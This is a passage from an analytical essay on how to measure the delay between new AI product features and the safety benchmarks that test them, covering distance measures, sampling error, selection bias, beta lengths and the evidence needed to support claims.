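A lag in days can also shrink while benchmarks fall further behind the products. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) separates three ways a test can be distant from current AI. Calendar distance is the time between a model's release and the publication of results about it. Generational distance depends on how many successors have come out since the test and how much they changed. System distance covers changes in the model's setup, such as its tools, memory, search access and reasoning effort.

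Iacono measured only calendar distance, in 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, but the newest models tested in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were about 455 to 722 days old. The results in a recent preprint therefore aren't necessarily about recent products, though these figures can't show what is typical of AI research because Iacono deliberately chose a varied set of papers.

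The lag can shrink in days while growing in model generations. If a developer replaces its model every 200 days and a benchmark appears 200 days after a launch, the benchmark is one generation late. If a later benchmark appears after 100 days but the developer now replaces its model every 50, the lag in days has halved, but the benchmark is two generations late.

Capability doesn't increase at a steady pace either. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. At the pace of about 12.5 points a year that *Frontier Lag* reports for 2023 to early 2026, 8 points would take almost eight months. A gap in points therefore doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate.

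System distance may matter most for safety benchmarks. Iacono notes that when a request triggers the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, another model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. A safety benchmark full of harmful requests could trigger this often, and its results would then partly describe the wrong model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that search access also affects a model's output. It warns that API tests that score only accuracy will miss other differences, such as whether safety mechanisms hold.

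A benchmark like AgentHarm, with its simulated tools, can be close to a launch in days and still far from the product.

### Small samples, famous features and longer betas

Most comparisons of the lag will involve only a few features, so chance alone can produce a large decline. Suppose again that lags of 2, 8 and 20 months are equally likely, for old and new features alike, and that an analyst picks three of each at random, with complete data for all six. The new average will be at most half the old one about 19% of the time.

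Reliable comparisons need many more features. If the true share of features that got a benchmark within 6 months had risen from one third to two thirds, an analyst would need about 35 features in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a smaller change would require more features. Chance matters if the claim is that the whole field has become faster, but not if the aim is only to describe the features in the sample.

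The choice of features can also bias the result. Famous features attract more benchmark builders and are easier to remember years later. A list of 2023 features may therefore contain only the famous ones, while a list of 2026 features also includes obscure ones that still have no benchmark. That would make the lag seem to grow. If the analyst instead starts from new benchmarks and looks up the features they test, the recent lags will be too short.

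Image input, video generation, speech, computer use and Agent Skills are all well known, and each has at least a partly suitable benchmark. Comparing these five can't show how often a feature gets no benchmark at all.

The best protection is to list every new feature in developers' release notes before searching for benchmarks. Checking what the search missed also helps. *Frontier Lag* sampled papers that its keywords hadn't found, and estimated that it had captured about 60% of the relevant papers in two large subject areas. The missed papers were, if anything, slightly further behind the best models.

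Release labels can also change over time. If betas lengthen from 2 months in the first period to 10 in the second, the lag measured from general availability falls by 8 months, even though users wait just as long for a benchmark. Any study that measures from general availability should therefore report how long betas lasted in each period.

### Evidence that would justify the claim

The dates for the five well-known features show no clear decline in the lag. When measured from first public access, the lags for computer use and Agent Skills were longer than those for image input and speech, which launched earlier, while the benchmark for video generation came out before the product. With so few features, this is also poor evidence that the lag has stayed the same or grown.

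A convincing study would start with a complete list of new features from several developers, with at least 35 features in each period. It would date each launch to first public access, and each benchmark to the day outsiders could first both read the paper and run the test. Two people would independently match benchmarks to features, using a written rule. The study would keep features without a benchmark in the data and track features from each period for the same length of time.

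The data would support the claim that the lag has shrunk if a clearly larger share of newer features than older ones had a benchmark within 6 months, and the Kaplan-Meier curves also showed shorter waits for the newer features. The result should hold within each kind of feature and under the other reasonable dates that a multiverse analysis would include.

This would be enough to say that users wait less time for a safety benchmark. Stronger claims need further evidence:

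| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Researchers respond faster | Individual teams take less time, or the lag falls by more than the growth in benchmarks per feature can explain |
| Safety research is catching up with development | The time from prototype to benchmark has fallen, so the shorter lag isn't just due to slower launches |
| Companies increasingly wait for public tests before calling a feature finished | More features have a benchmark by general availability, and betas haven't become longer |
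| Benchmarks keep up with current products | Benchmarks arrive fewer model generations late and work with the tools and settings that customers use |

The analyst should also decide in advance what result would count against the claim. Before testing whether its gap was growing, *Frontier Lag* registered that a clearly negative trend would contradict its thesis. Bin Tareaf and colleagues registered their study only after finishing the analysis, which gives readers less protection against a choice of rules that happened to produce a striking result. For the feature lag, the analyst could register the main launch date, the smallest increase in the 6-month share worth reporting, and the rule that a flat or falling share would count against a decline in the lag.
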